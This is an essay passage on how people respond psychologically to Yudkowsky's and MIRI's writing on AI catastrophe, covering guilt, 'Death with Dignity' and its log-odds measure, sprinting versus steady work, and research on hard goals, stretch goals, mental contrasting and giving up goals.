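People who are already anxious may be drawn to AI safety or to essays about catastrophe. In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango warn that conversations about these subjects can worsen existing conditions. In *Mental health resources tailored for EAs*, the writer says that trying to live up to effective altruism as fully as possible worsened tendencies that were already there. In a parallel from another field, the University of Bristol's *Do no harm* reports that two-thirds of the UK mental health researchers who responded to a survey had experienced a mental health condition themselves, and that those researchers had much higher rates of burnout.

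Selection of this kind could produce a large difference even if the essays had no effect. Suppose that 40% of people with an anxious temperament are distressed at any time, compared with 10% of everyone else. If one in ten people in the general population has an anxious temperament, 13% of the population will be distressed. If four in ten of Yudkowsky's readers have one, 22% of them will be distressed. Researchers could detect this by comparing anxious readers with equally anxious people who haven't read him, since 40% of each group would be distressed if the essays had no effect.

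Poor working conditions may also have caused the distress. One LessWrong commenter thought that people burned out because they faced high expectations with little power or support, or because they had counted on a community that turned out not to be there. Jobs in AI safety are often insecure. Of 647 people who had completed at least one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had completed two or more. Burnout has also risen in neighbouring industries. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) found an increase of 11 percentage points in a year among the technology workers it surveyed.

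Bad conditions and frightening ideas can reinforce each other. Another LessWrong commenter had heard people justify poor conditions by saying that AI risk was an emergency and managers had no time to improve them. In that case, better management might prevent the distress, but the sense of emergency would still be part of its cause.

Fear may also be a normal response to believing that powerful AI will arrive soon. A healthy thirty-year-old has roughly a 1% or 2% chance of dying in the next ten years. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI alone believes their risk is at least five times that. They could find this upsetting without having read anything about heroic effort. But fear doesn't explain the guilt that 56% of Greenberg's respondents reported. It also fits Taylor's case badly, because she doubted that AGI was as close as her colleagues thought.

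Isolation could make any of these problems worse. Taylor lost touch with people who might have questioned what she was hearing, and her workplace discouraged researchers from discussing their projects with one another. But a former CFAR worker said their friendships outside the community had grown stronger while they worked there, so the ideas don't always cut people off. Brennan found similar differences between healthy rationalist houses and high-demand groups.

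The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The essays cause distress | People feel worse after reading them than equally worried people who read only about the danger |
| Anxious people are drawn to the essays | Readers were already more anxious than others before they started reading |
| Working conditions are bad | People feel better when they get secure jobs and good managers, even if their beliefs stay the same |
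| People expect powerful AI soon | Distress rises and falls with their forecasts, including among people who have never read Yudkowsky |
| Small groups isolate people | Equally committed people cope better if they have close friends outside the community |

Several of these could be true at once. A study could estimate the size of each by recruiting people when they apply for AI safety fellowships, before they know whether they have a place. Researchers would record each applicant's anxiety, forecasts, friendships and reading, then repeat the questions every year. Rejected applicants would be especially useful, because many would share the successful applicants' beliefs but not their working conditions. Some applicants would already have read Yudkowsky, so the researchers would also need to recruit younger people to find out what readers were like before they read him.

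### The costs that Yudkowsky admitted

Yudkowsky was open about the possibility of distress. He warned some readers away, reported that his defeats in the role-playing games had "wrecked" him for two days, and told readers that losing hurts.

Yudkowsky's warnings are a good answer to anyone who accuses him of luring people in with promises of glory, and a reader who continues after them has accepted some of the risk. But his two bad days after a game are a poor guide to the size of that risk. He knew when he had lost, and he could stop playing. Someone working on AI safety may go years without knowing whether their work has helped, and quitting won't remove the danger they fear.

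The warnings may also fail to persuade the people who need them most. Readers who value their comfort will probably take the advice and leave, but those with a strong sense of duty may think it selfish to protect themselves, particularly since Yudkowsky made an exception for people with something to protect. They might learn more from what he did after the two losses, when he stopped playing instead of treating the pain as a sign that he should try harder.

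## Proposals to keep the effort without the guilt or the expectation of victory

Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, and others who think the danger is real and calls for unusual effort have rewritten the advice on how to live with it. They disagree about how much hope a person needs, but they want people to be able to work for years on a problem they may not solve.

### Soares on guilt and the word "try"

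Soares wrote the essay series *Replacing Guilt* for people who motivate themselves by feeling bad. He keeps one of the harshest ideas in the 2008 essays, that only what actually happens counts, but draws a gentler conclusion from it. He argues that once someone has learned what they can from a mistake, more guilt won't change the result, and they should take whichever available action is most likely to lead to a good future.

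Soares explains in *Don't steer with guilt* that guilt is a strange tool because people use it as a threat to avoid certain futures, and if the threat works, they never feel guilty. On this account, guilt isn't working as a deterrent for someone who feels it every evening. Harry Potter's rule that "it's always your fault" makes the deterrent useless, because something bad always happens and the person feels guilty whatever they do.

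A person can therefore care about a result without punishing themselves over it. If a researcher misses a deadline because the experiments took twice as long as expected, caring about the work is enough reason to allow more time next time. Spending the weekend in self-reproach as well achieves nothing and may spoil Monday's work. But Soares's rule doesn't settle how much work is enough. Someone who always looks for the most useful action can still count every holiday as a loss, unless they notice that resting is sometimes that action.

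Soares also suggests spending a few weeks without using the word "try", or any synonym, about oneself. Someone stuck on a mathematics problem then can't say "I'm trying to solve it", and "I'm solving it" may not be true, so they have to describe what they are doing. They might have to admit that they are staring at the page until enough time has passed to give up without embarrassment. Or they might be following one promising approach, with two more in reserve and a plan to ask for help if all three fail. A failed approach then leads to the next one instead of to "well, I tried".

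This exposes the same excuse that Yudkowsky attacked in "Trying to Try", but Soares doesn't think more willpower is the solution. People playing football sprint until they are exhausted because they want to score, while someone who sets out only to sprint has to decide at every pause whether they have done enough. When Soares ran MIRI, he had no idea how to "try to run MIRI", but he could look at his list of priorities, find the biggest bottleneck and work on that.

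This advice is useful for people who constantly check whether their effort is sincere, because it turns their attention to the task. The risk is that they lose sight of the goal, which Soares describes doing when a friend taught him to fence. He concentrated on hitting the friend's sword until the friend reminded him that the goal was to hit the person holding it. People absorbed in small tasks need to check now and then that the tasks still serve their larger goal. Soares offers the method from his own experience and doesn't claim to have tested it on others.

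In a later essay in the series, *Dark, Not Colorless*, Soares tells readers to accept that they may lose and to "let go of dreams of total victory". Yudkowsky went further in 2022 and told his own readers to expect to lose.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. Because of the date, many readers wondered whether he was serious. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had approved, a colleague explained that the title was a joke, and so was the last answer, in which Yudkowsky pretends that the whole post is a joke. The pessimism was real, and Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

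He thought the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and he knew that few people can work hard for that. So he proposed a different goal, which he called dignity and measured in log odds. If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, then:

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds.

| Change in the chance of survival | Percentage points added | Bits added |
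|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |

The last two changes are equally valuable to anyone who wants humanity to survive, since each raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. But the change from 1% to 2% adds about 18 times as many bits.

The scale is meant to motivate people by giving them credit for progress that would barely show as a percentage. Such progress can also add up. Suppose the chance of survival is 1% and ten projects each double the odds. The first project adds only one percentage point, but after all ten the chance is about 91%. The seventh adds 17 points, but only because the first six came before it. Yudkowsky warned readers not to hope for this. He expected a few projects to contribute a few bits, more bad news to cancel them out, and then everyone to die.

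A reader's summary, *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, describes three options for someone who cares about survival but sees no good way to achieve it. They can change their psychology so that long odds don't discourage them, which is hard. They can convince themselves that the odds are better than they are, but that error will spread to their other beliefs. Or they can change their goal from survival to improving the odds, as Yudkowsky proposes. The summary compares this last option to "Trying to Try", which is awkward for him because in that 2008 essay he told readers to aim to flip a switch, not merely to improve their chance of flipping it. However, dignity depends on how much a project improves the odds, so a useless project earns none however hard people work on it. But nobody can measure those odds, and people can still flatter themselves about their own contribution.

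### Where log odds mislead

Log odds rise whenever the chance of survival rises, so at any one moment the plan with the highest log odds also has the best chance. But when people don't know how hard the problem is, the plan that earns the most bits on average may not be the one with the best chance of survival.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the chance of survival is 50% if it is easy and 1% if it is hard. One project would raise the chance from 50% to 55% if alignment is easy, and another would raise it from 1% to 2% if alignment is hard. Neither would help in the other case.

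| Project | Average gain in survival | Average gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Helps if alignment is easy | 2.5 points | 0.14 bits |
| Helps if alignment is hard | 0.5 points | 0.51 bits |

Someone who collects bits will choose the project for the hard case and give up four-fifths of the possible gain in survival.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that averaging bits can even make ignorance look valuable. If the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the overall chance is 0.55%, or about −7.5 bits. If research then settled which figure is right, the average would be about −8.3 bits. The research would seem to lower the average by 0.8 bits, although it would not have made anyone less safe.

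Yudkowsky replied that people should aim to maximize the ordinary probability of survival in the long run, and that he meant bits as a short-term target while that probability is tiny. He compared this to a gambler who refuses a 51% chance of doubling all their money because of the 49% chance of going bankrupt. The bet is profitable on average, but a bankrupt gambler can't take the good bets that come later. The comparison is reasonable if later opportunities will exist and gains multiply one another, as in the example of the ten projects. The commenter doubted that anyone could consistently expect many such gains, since a person who did should already think survival likely.

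Yudkowsky seems to have used ordinary probability to decide how hard he himself should work. He wrote that he had fought hardest when he put humanity's chances at around 50%, and had burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was taking time partly off and trying a little less hard. An extra bit, which doubles the odds of survival, raises a 50% chance by about 17 percentage points but a 1% chance by only about one. His choice makes sense if he was measuring his work by the lives it might save, but not if he valued every bit equally.

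### Why he warned against desperate acts

Much of the post is about the danger that people who expect to lose will think they have nothing left to protect. Yudkowsky imagines a reader with a clever scheme who says that everyone should act as though it will work, because otherwise they are all dead. He answers that people who reason this way usually do it repeatedly, assuming away each unpleasant fact they meet. If someone makes five such assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one in 100,000 chance of being real. Their scheme also uses up money and trust that more realistic projects need.

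Yudkowsky also discusses robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people asked to weigh the consequences will think at once of prison, insurance costs and what would happen if everybody did the same. Others count only the poor people helped, and treat everything else as an objection to calculating consequences. Yudkowsky tells the second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. For a similar reason, he rejects lying to keep people calm. If good people lie, nobody can believe them when a real opportunity arises and they need to cooperate.

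His most memorable argument is "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", meaning that there is no reason to break a moral rule if breaking it won't save the world. This argument restrains only pessimists. One commenter argued for breaking moral rules whenever this would improve the odds by about one in 100,000, which would save an average of 80,000 of the eight billion people alive. Others replied that most people can't judge effects that small and often mistake harm for benefit. Their reply offers better protection because it also applies to people who think they can win.

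This time Yudkowsky put his firmest prohibitions beside the request for effort, rather than in separate essays as he had in 2008. He also admitted that some of his self-described fans did not seem safe to be around in a crisis. He wrote that he had failed to teach them what he knew, and that if he had understood this earlier, he would have warned them not to try.

### Playing to win from a losing position

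Readers reacted to the post in opposite ways. One wrote that it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they saw they couldn't leave it to the experts. A computer science student at MIT wrote that it had convinced two people in a group of three friends not to work on AI safety. Neither comment shows the average effect, but a motivational device that drives capable people away has a serious drawback.

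Within days, a LessWrong writer called landfish offered a replacement in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The term "outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an out is a card or an opponent's mistake that could still save a losing player. A player who is far behind will almost always lose by only trying to limit the damage, so a good player works out what could still win the game and prepares for it, knowing that it probably won't happen.

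In landfish's view, this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better name. An internet search for "dying with dignity" turns up terminally ill patients who have chosen to end their lives, which suggests the opposite of fighting on. For landfish, imagining a good future is a reason to get up in the morning, and a person can keep that hope while admitting the odds are bad.

The reply also distinguishes a reasonable gamble from a fantasy. Suppose survival requires three independent things, each with a 20% chance. The chance of all three is 0.8%. Someone who raises one of them to 40% doubles the total to 1.6%, even though the other two probably won't happen. They can work on their part without pretending the others will happen.

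The best objection in the comments was that Magic players know which cards are in their deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A plan might have a 2% chance of working but ruin other ways to survive that its author hasn't thought of. If those had a combined 3% chance, the plan would make survival less likely, though its author would feel that they were playing to win. Another commenter feared that a hundred people each following the slogan would work at cross-purposes. landfish answered that the larger problem was people failing to look for good plans at all, and that people drawn to destructive schemes tend to be bad at carrying them out. The critic agreed that most readers would benefit, but pointed out that "it doesn't take many" to do great damage.

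### A small part in a long campaign

In "Freaking Out About X-Risk Doesn't Help", an organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, rejects the heroic picture more completely. The organiser writes that if the world ends, it won't be our fault, and there may have been nothing we could do. In the organiser's view, preventing it will take small contributions from many people, some of whom may not make them. The essay calls it delusional to work on the problem believing there must be a way to fix it single-handedly, and gives heroic responsibility as an example of this belief.

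The organiser objects on practical grounds that constant urgency makes people look serious but also makes them switch between short projects. Some who join PauseAI US become frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and would rather post a video that might go viral. They accuse the organiser of not taking the danger seriously because the organiser's plan runs for three to six years. The organiser suspects that many of them repeat a three-year forecast because it promises an end to the strain, since by then they will either have succeeded or be dead.

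One reader asked whether this meant giving up on the possibility that AI becomes dangerous very soon. The organiser asked whether the people in a hurry were really working on that possibility or only panicking about it. In an example with invented numbers, someone who sprints does 1.3 years' worth of useful work each year for three years, then burns out and stops. Someone who works steadily does one year's worth each year for up to ten years. If everything is decided within three years, the sprinter does more, 3.9 years' worth against 3. If it takes ten years, the steady worker does 10 and the sprinter still does 3.9. With these numbers, sprinting is better on average only for someone at least 87% sure of the three-year deadline.

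Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, had already considered this choice in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). People had told her that they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She thinks this can make sense, depending on how long the emergency will last and how well people understand what to do about it. Skipping a night's sleep may help someone meet a deadline in five hours, but not one in a year. Working long hours at a dull job makes sense for someone who would otherwise lose their home, because they know that paying the mortgage will solve the problem.

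Salamon thought the most dangerous period with AI might be a couple of years away or more than thirty. Her argument depends less on this than on her belief that people have a poor understanding of how to make AI safe. Someone who doesn't know which skill will matter is usually better off staying healthy, curious and capable than giving all that up for one narrow task. She allows that people with an unusually good plan might be right to sacrifice more, though she has doubts even about them. Her argument still works if AI is closer than she expected, because having less time doesn't help people know what to do.

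She also offers a way to check whether a sense of emergency is helping. For some people it is a wake-up call, and they drop pointless obligations, face conflicts they had been avoiding, and spend time with friends now instead of later. Others rely on stimulants, live in a house nobody would want to live in, and say they have no time for exercise or textbooks. Salamon opposes postponing love or children because of AI. She thinks people who put aside their deepest personal goals may lose touch with their ability to care about anything, though she admits this is probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

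A reader added that emergencies can be attractive. In a fire, every move is forced, so a person doesn't have to weigh options or take responsibility for the rest of their life. That may explain why some people hold on to a sense of emergency even when it makes them less useful.

### From solving the problem to stopping it

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a small group to solve the technical problem before anyone built a powerful AI. By 2022 he thought nobody would solve it in time and restraint by the most careful companies would not help much. He wrote in "Death with Dignity" that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world about a year later.

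If one careless company is enough to cause the disaster, only an agreement that binds all of them can prevent it. MIRI adopted such an agreement as its aim, and Duleba wrote in 2024 that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of the most advanced AI development would save humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that it doesn't matter who builds a superintelligence or how good their intentions are. In April 2026 Yudkowsky published the essay "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction".

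*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a hostile review of the book, says that Yudkowsky now rejects the possibility of ever aligning AI with human values. That overstates his view, since he said in 2022 that he wasn't claiming alignment was impossible in principle. In a later interview he said that nobody would solve it in a few years, and that he hoped people would use the time gained by stopping AI development to enhance human intelligence. Stopping would then leave the problem to more capable people.

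Watkins thinks Yudkowsky is really writing about his fear of death, and quotes Yudkowsky's eulogy for his brother Yehuda, who died at 19. That fear may be part of Yudkowsky's motivation, but it doesn't affect whether his argument is correct, and Watkins doesn't claim in the review to know whether AI will kill everyone.

The new aim addresses the complaint that, under the old plan, a secret team would have decided for everyone else. Governments that sign a treaty can at least claim to represent their people. But a treaty has to be enforced, and Yudkowsky has proposed that governments be willing to attack a data centre that breaks the rules, which could start a war. His defenders point out that an attack by governments under a published policy is very different from violence by individuals, which "Death with Dignity" argued against.

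By September 2026 people inside the industry wanted restraint too, and an Axios headline described the labs as begging for someone to slow the race. A slowdown is a smaller demand than a shutdown. It is a good plan if researchers can make AI safe with a few more years of work, but it only postpones the disaster if Yudkowsky is right that they can't.

### How large people think the danger is

The case for slowing down doesn't depend on sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is far more hopeful, putting the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Even MIRI's staff disagreed. Five researchers there answered a colleague's survey in about 2021, and they put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The colleague warned that so few answers might not represent the rest of the staff, and wrote in 2022 that most people working full-time on alignment thought the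 danger was much lower than Yudkowsky did.

These are personal judgements, and they cover different outcomes and periods. But the differences affect what a given piece of progress is worth:

| Estimated chance of survival | Chance after the odds double | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 30% | 46% | 16 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

Two people can therefore agree about how useful some research is and still react to it very differently. In one LessWrong discussion, a participant imagined a great success that would cut their own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The success looks ten times as valuable to the participant, whose estimate falls by ten percentage points instead of one, but the changes in log odds are similar, at about 1.2 bits for the participant and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. Their disagreement is about how much else has to go right.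 Log odds are more useful for finding disagreements like this than for choosing a plan.

With eight billion people alive, even a 10% risk amounts to 800 million deaths on average. The calculation should also include Yudkowsky's old argument for hurrying, which is that about 150,000 people die each day and a safe superintelligence might prevent those deaths. A ten-year delay could therefore allow up to 550 million deaths. If only people alive today count, the delay would have to lower the risk by about seven percentage points to be worthwhile. A much smaller reduction would be enough if future generations count as well, or if superintelligence could not end death so quickly.

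### Yudkowsky on staying sane

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which he posted in December 2025, he says he usually answers, "By having a great distaste for drama, and remembering that it's not about me." He doubted that a longer explanation would help anyone, but wrote one because Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong site, thought he should.

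The answer fits his refusal in 2002 to announce that he had almost destroyed the world. It is also good advice for readers who see themselves as the hero or the villain of the story. But as the title suggests, he doesn't think he can teach it, and knowing that the story isn't about them may not help people much if they are frightened for their children.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is more sympathetic to them. In April 2022, when many LessWrong readers suddenly became more pessimistic, its writer advised them to be gentle with themselves, to be patient about helping, and not to act rashly or alone. The writer still thinks this was good advice, but came to see that it left out how to bear the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everything they value within a decade or two.

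### Whether this abandons the 2008 position

Yudkowsky can fairly claim to have followed his own earlier rules about belief. In "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" he told readers to keep every reason for failure in view and not to raise their estimate of success just to feel better. "Death with Dignity" follows the same rule after fourteen more years of bad news. He also still demands unusual methods, and his technical institute went outside its training and comfort zone when it started campaigning for an international treaty.

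Yudkowsky's standard for judging effort has changed much more. In the old essays he recognised only winning and failing, and warned that people who expect to fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. In the newer post he tells readers to expect failure and gives them credit for each improvement in the odds. He now says that people can't fight at their maximum all the time, and that he can be a little kind to himself. In 2008 he mainly told readers who couldn't bear the sacrifice to do something else.

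By the old standard, MIRI's attempt to solve alignment was a failure. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he was sad about the likely outcome but not about having tried, because without the attempt people might have died wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough.

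## What psychology has found about hard goals, expectations and giving up

Nobody appears to have published a study that tests the 2008 essays or compares their readers with other people. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of how LessWrong members discuss the risks of AI, reports that academics have paid the forum little attention. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* surveyed 71 effective altruists who rank existential risk above every other cause, but it asked them about the morality of human extinction, not about effort or distress.

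CFAR, whose workshops teach the five-minute exercise, has come closest to a test. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared the survey answers of 135 people shortly before a four-day workshop with their answers about a year later. On average they had become slightly happier (by 0.19 standard deviations), more conscientious (0.24) and more confident that they could solve problems (0.16), and felt less stuck in their lives (0.31). They were also a little more emotionally stable. They didn't work longer hours, and they were no more or less driven by other people's extreme expectations.

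This is mildly reassuring about distress, but the study had no control group, and the workshops teach many things besides the ideas in the essays. Keys also had no later happiness score for about a third of the 196 people who filled in the first survey. If their happiness had fallen by about 0.37 standard deviations, the average gain would disappear.

All the other evidence is indirect, because it comes from people with ordinary goals. It bears on three questions the essays' admirers and critics disagree about: whether aiming at a result works better than doing one's best, whether people can intend to win without expecting to, and what harm comes from never giving up.

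### Aiming at a result or doing one's best

Yudkowsky's complaint about "trying" resembles one of the best-supported ideas in the psychology of work, that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with vague or easy ones. In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a specific, difficult goal, tell others to do their best, and compare the results. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed a theory from such research over more than 35 years. *Goal Missed, Self Hit* (Höpfner and Keith, 2021) refers to over 1,000 studies that link such goals to better performance and more persistence. *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance* (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987) had already found strong support for the idea. It pooled research from 1966 to 1984 that compared hard goals with easy ones, and specific hard goals with "do best" instructions or no goal.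 Yudkowsky gave the likely reason, that someone who only has to do their best can accept almost any result.

The kind of goal matters, though. *Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses* includes figures from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) by Williamson and colleagues. The last column of this table gives the average effect on performance in standard deviations. The examples in the table are invented.

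| Goal in sport | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Follow through on every shot | 1.36 |
| Performance | Make eight free throws out of ten | 0.44 |
| Outcome | Win the match | 0.09 |
| All goals together | | 0.47 |

An effect of 0.47 would put an average athlete ahead of about 68% of comparable athletes who had no such goal, while an effect of 0.09 would put them ahead of only about 54%. "Win, or fail" is an outcome goal, the kind that helped least. Soares's advice to describe what one is doing leads to something more like a process goal. The effect for process goals is so large that bigger studies may find a smaller one, and telling athletes to win may add little because they already want to. But the pattern is plausible for AI safety too, since researchers can tell much sooner whether they ran an experiment properly than whether they have saved humanity.

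Goals can also be too hard. In *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change*, Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017) reviewed 141 papers on randomised trials and concluded that the best goals are "difficult but achievable". They also found that goals work better when people set them in public, face to face, or as a group. Someone who reads an essay alone and privately resolves to do the impossible has none of these advantages.

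Hard goals help less as tasks become more complex. They help people who already know how to do a task, because those people mainly need to work faster or longer. People facing a new problem need to find a method first. In experiments by Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989), people learning to predict share prices did worse with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) cites this work for the point that people often spend too much effort looking for new strategies, because they can't tell in advance how much the search will help.

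AI safety is more like the share-price task than free throws, and it takes far longer than any of these experiments. The research therefore supports Yudkowsky's objection to vague effort better than it supports his remedy. A researcher could follow both by setting specific targets for learning, such as testing three explanations of a failure by the end of the month.

Missing a hard goal has its own drawbacks. Locke recommended that laboratory researchers set goals only 10% of participants can reach, which produces the best performance but means that 90% fail. Someone who took on a new goal that hard every year for ten years would have a 35% chance of missing all of them, if each attempt were independent.

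To test the effect of a single failure, Höpfner and Keith asked 185 volunteers, nearly all women, to solve at least seven out of ten intelligence-test questions. They then told some that they had succeeded and others that they had failed, regardless of their real scores. Those who believed they had failed had lower mood, self-esteem and motivation than those who believed they had succeeded. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, with 86 people, in which they varied how hard the task was.

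The participants answered questions minutes after a test that didn't matter much to them, so the experiments can't show whether the effect fades or builds up over a career. They do suggest that Yudkowsky's reaction to losing his role-playing games was an extreme case of a normal reaction. A field that relies on nearly impossible goals should expect its members to need help coping with failure.

### Stretch goals

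Companies sometimes set "stretch goals", which Curtin University, in *Stretch goals not the rule for riches for all businesses*, describes as "seemingly impossible". Supporters think these goals force people to invent new methods, much as Yudkowsky hoped an impossible problem would. Gary and colleagues point out that the evidence usually comes from companies chosen because they succeeded, so they ran two experiments that also included the failures.

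Participants managed a simulated airline for three rounds of ten simulated years, starting from the beginning each time. Each quarter, they decided how many aircraft to order, how many staff to hire, what to charge, and how much to spend on marketing. If they grew too fast, service got worse and customers left. The researchers randomly assigned participants either a moderate profit goal, which about half of the participants in earlier trials had reached, or a stretch goal, which about a tenth had reached. The first experiment used 39 teams of managers with an average age of 36. The second used 59 students working alone.

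Only 19% of the teams and 13% of the students with stretch goals reached them or came close. Average profits were not reliably higher than with moderate goals, but profits varied much more. Among the teams, the median profit was $6 million with a stretch goal and more than $110 million with a moderate one, but with so few teams the difference could be due to chance.

Gary and colleagues say that many participants abandoned the stretch goal, but they did not count how many. They measured commitment with a questionnaire before each round of the second experiment. Students with stretch goals and students with moderate goals began about equally committed, but by the third round the stretch group's score had fallen from 5.4 to 4.0, while the moderate group's had risen from 5.8 to 6.1. From these scores and past profits, the researchers estimated that the stretch group was privately aiming 47%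 below its goals and the moderate group 18% below its own.

The same data also contain an argument for attempting the impossible, although this finding looks bad for that advice. The stretch goal for students was about $820 million. The students with moderate goals averaged $149 million, and their results were so close together that none of them can have reached $820 million. Four of the 30 students with stretch goals reached it or came close. If ten people each had the same 13% chance and worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 75%. Someone who needs a single outstanding result, and doesn't care about the rest, may therefore prefer stretch goals. The researchers make a similar exception for winner-take-all markets.

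The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage, because the researchers paid students bonuses only for reaching their assigned goals, so those with moderate goals had no financial reason to aim higher. Students could also go bankrupt without hurting anyone and start again, and other people had already shown that the target was reachable. In AI safety, a wide spread of results is attractive only where failures are similarly harmless and easy to recover from, as they are in most theoretical research.

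### Intending to win without expecting to

Yudkowsky asks people to intend to solve a problem while keeping every obstacle in view and leaving a low estimate of success unchanged. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied a very similar combination, which she calls mental contrasting, in which people first imagine a future they want and then the obstacles to it. *Future thought and behaviour change* (Oettingen, 2012) distinguishes such imagined futures from expectations, which are judgements about how likely a future is. For example, a student with almost no chance of a top grade can still enjoy imagining one.

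Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, describe the original experiments. In the first, 136 female students in Berlin each named their most important problem with another person, such as getting on better with a partner. They rated the chance of a happy ending from 1 to 7, and how important it was to them. Each student then listed four good things about a happy ending and four obstacles, and the researchers divided them into three groups:

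- One group wrote about two good things and two obstacles in turn, always starting with a good thing.
- One group wrote only about the good things.
- One group wrote only about the obstacles.

Afterwards the students chose four unfinished sentences to complete. Some of the sentences led naturally to making a plan, and the number of these that students chose was the measure of their commitment. In the group that considered both sides, the more students expected to succeed, the more planning sentences they chose. The correlation was 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other two groups it was zero.

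In the second experiment, the researchers asked 95 first-year students about studying abroad. Two weeks later, they wrote to ask how disappointed the students would be if they never went. Disappointment again followed expectations only in the contrasting group, with a correlation of 0.46. Mental contrasting therefore seems to strengthen commitment to goals that people think they can reach and weaken it for goals they think they can't. Kappes et al. (2012), in *Mental contrasting and the self-regulation of responding to negative feedback*, describe this weakening as active disengagement.

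That is a problem for Yudkowsky's advice. A reader who follows it thinks about the goal and everything in its way, which is roughly what the contrasting group did. If they also believe they have a 2% chance, the experiments suggest that they will usually become less committed. The "awful tension" he described is then a real psychological difficulty, which most people probably resolve by caring less.

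But the experiments don't show that everyone must. A correlation of 0.44 leaves about four-fifths of the differences in planning unexplained. In the first experiment, students with low expectations in the contrasting group did not make clearly fewer plans than those in the other groups, though the second experiment found a clearer drop in disappointment. The students were also thinking about relationships and travel. The protocol for a later review, *Mental contrasting as a behaviour change technique*, raises the possibility that people will change their behaviour despite low expectations if they value the goal enough. Survival is about as valuable as a goal can be, but no one has run the experiment with people who think humanity has a 2% chance of surviving.

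Oettingen also treats commitment that ignores the odds as irrational. This view makes sense for most personal goals, such as studying abroad, but less sense when a goal is valuable enough to justify trying despite a low chance of success.

Researchers can get around the difficulty by committing to a goal with better odds. Suppose a researcher thinks they have a 2% chance of solving alignment but a 60% chance of building a useful test for deception within a year. Imagining the obstacles to the test should make them more determined to build it, and they don't have to change their estimate for alignment. The later proposals to count small improvements or work on one part of a long campaign similarly give people goals they are more likely to reach. However, the researcher may settle for tests that are easy to build but do little to make AI safe.

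The experiments also don't show whether false confidence helps, as it seems to have helped Bill Atkinson when he worked out overlapping windows. Oettingen reports that people who expect success usually try harder and perform better. But expectations tend to reflect past performance, so these people may do better because they are already better at the task. Her experiments changed how people thought about a goal without trying to change what they expected, so they can't show what would happen if someone deliberately raised a person's expectations above what the evidence supports. She finds that pleasant fantasies, unlike expectations of success, can reduce effort, perhaps because people enjoy the success in advance and don't prepare for obstacles.

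*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) supports mental contrasting as a practical technique. It combined 24 results, covering 15,907 people, on mental contrasting paired with plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". People who used both were more likely to reach their goals, with an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The effect was 0.47 when an experimenter guided people and 0.28 when they worked from documents, which is closer to reading an essay. Wang and colleagues think the true effects may be smaller, because researchers publish successful studies more often. The analysis measured whether people reached their goals, so it can't confirm that low expectations weaken commitment.

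### What people gain and lose by giving up

*Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* presents this loss of commitment as useful, because people who drop an unrealistic wish can spend their time and energy on something else. Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues have made a similar argument about goals in general. They distinguish the ability to let go of an unattainable goal from the ability to take up a new one. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* describes their theory that letting go spares people repeated failure and frees their resources, while a new goal gives their lives meaning.

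The newest meta-analysis broadly supports the distinction. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, gathered 235 studies of people who had trouble reaching their goals. They also examined flexible striving, a general readiness to adjust goals and methods to circumstances. The table shows average correlations, with asterisks on those that could easily be due to chance.

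| Outcome | Letting go | Taking up a new goal | Flexible striving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing, such as life satisfaction | −0.03* | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Distress, such as depression or anxiety | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Progress towards goals | −0.13 | 0.10* | 0.16 |
| Impaired functioning, including burnout | 0.16 | −0.15* | −0.14* |

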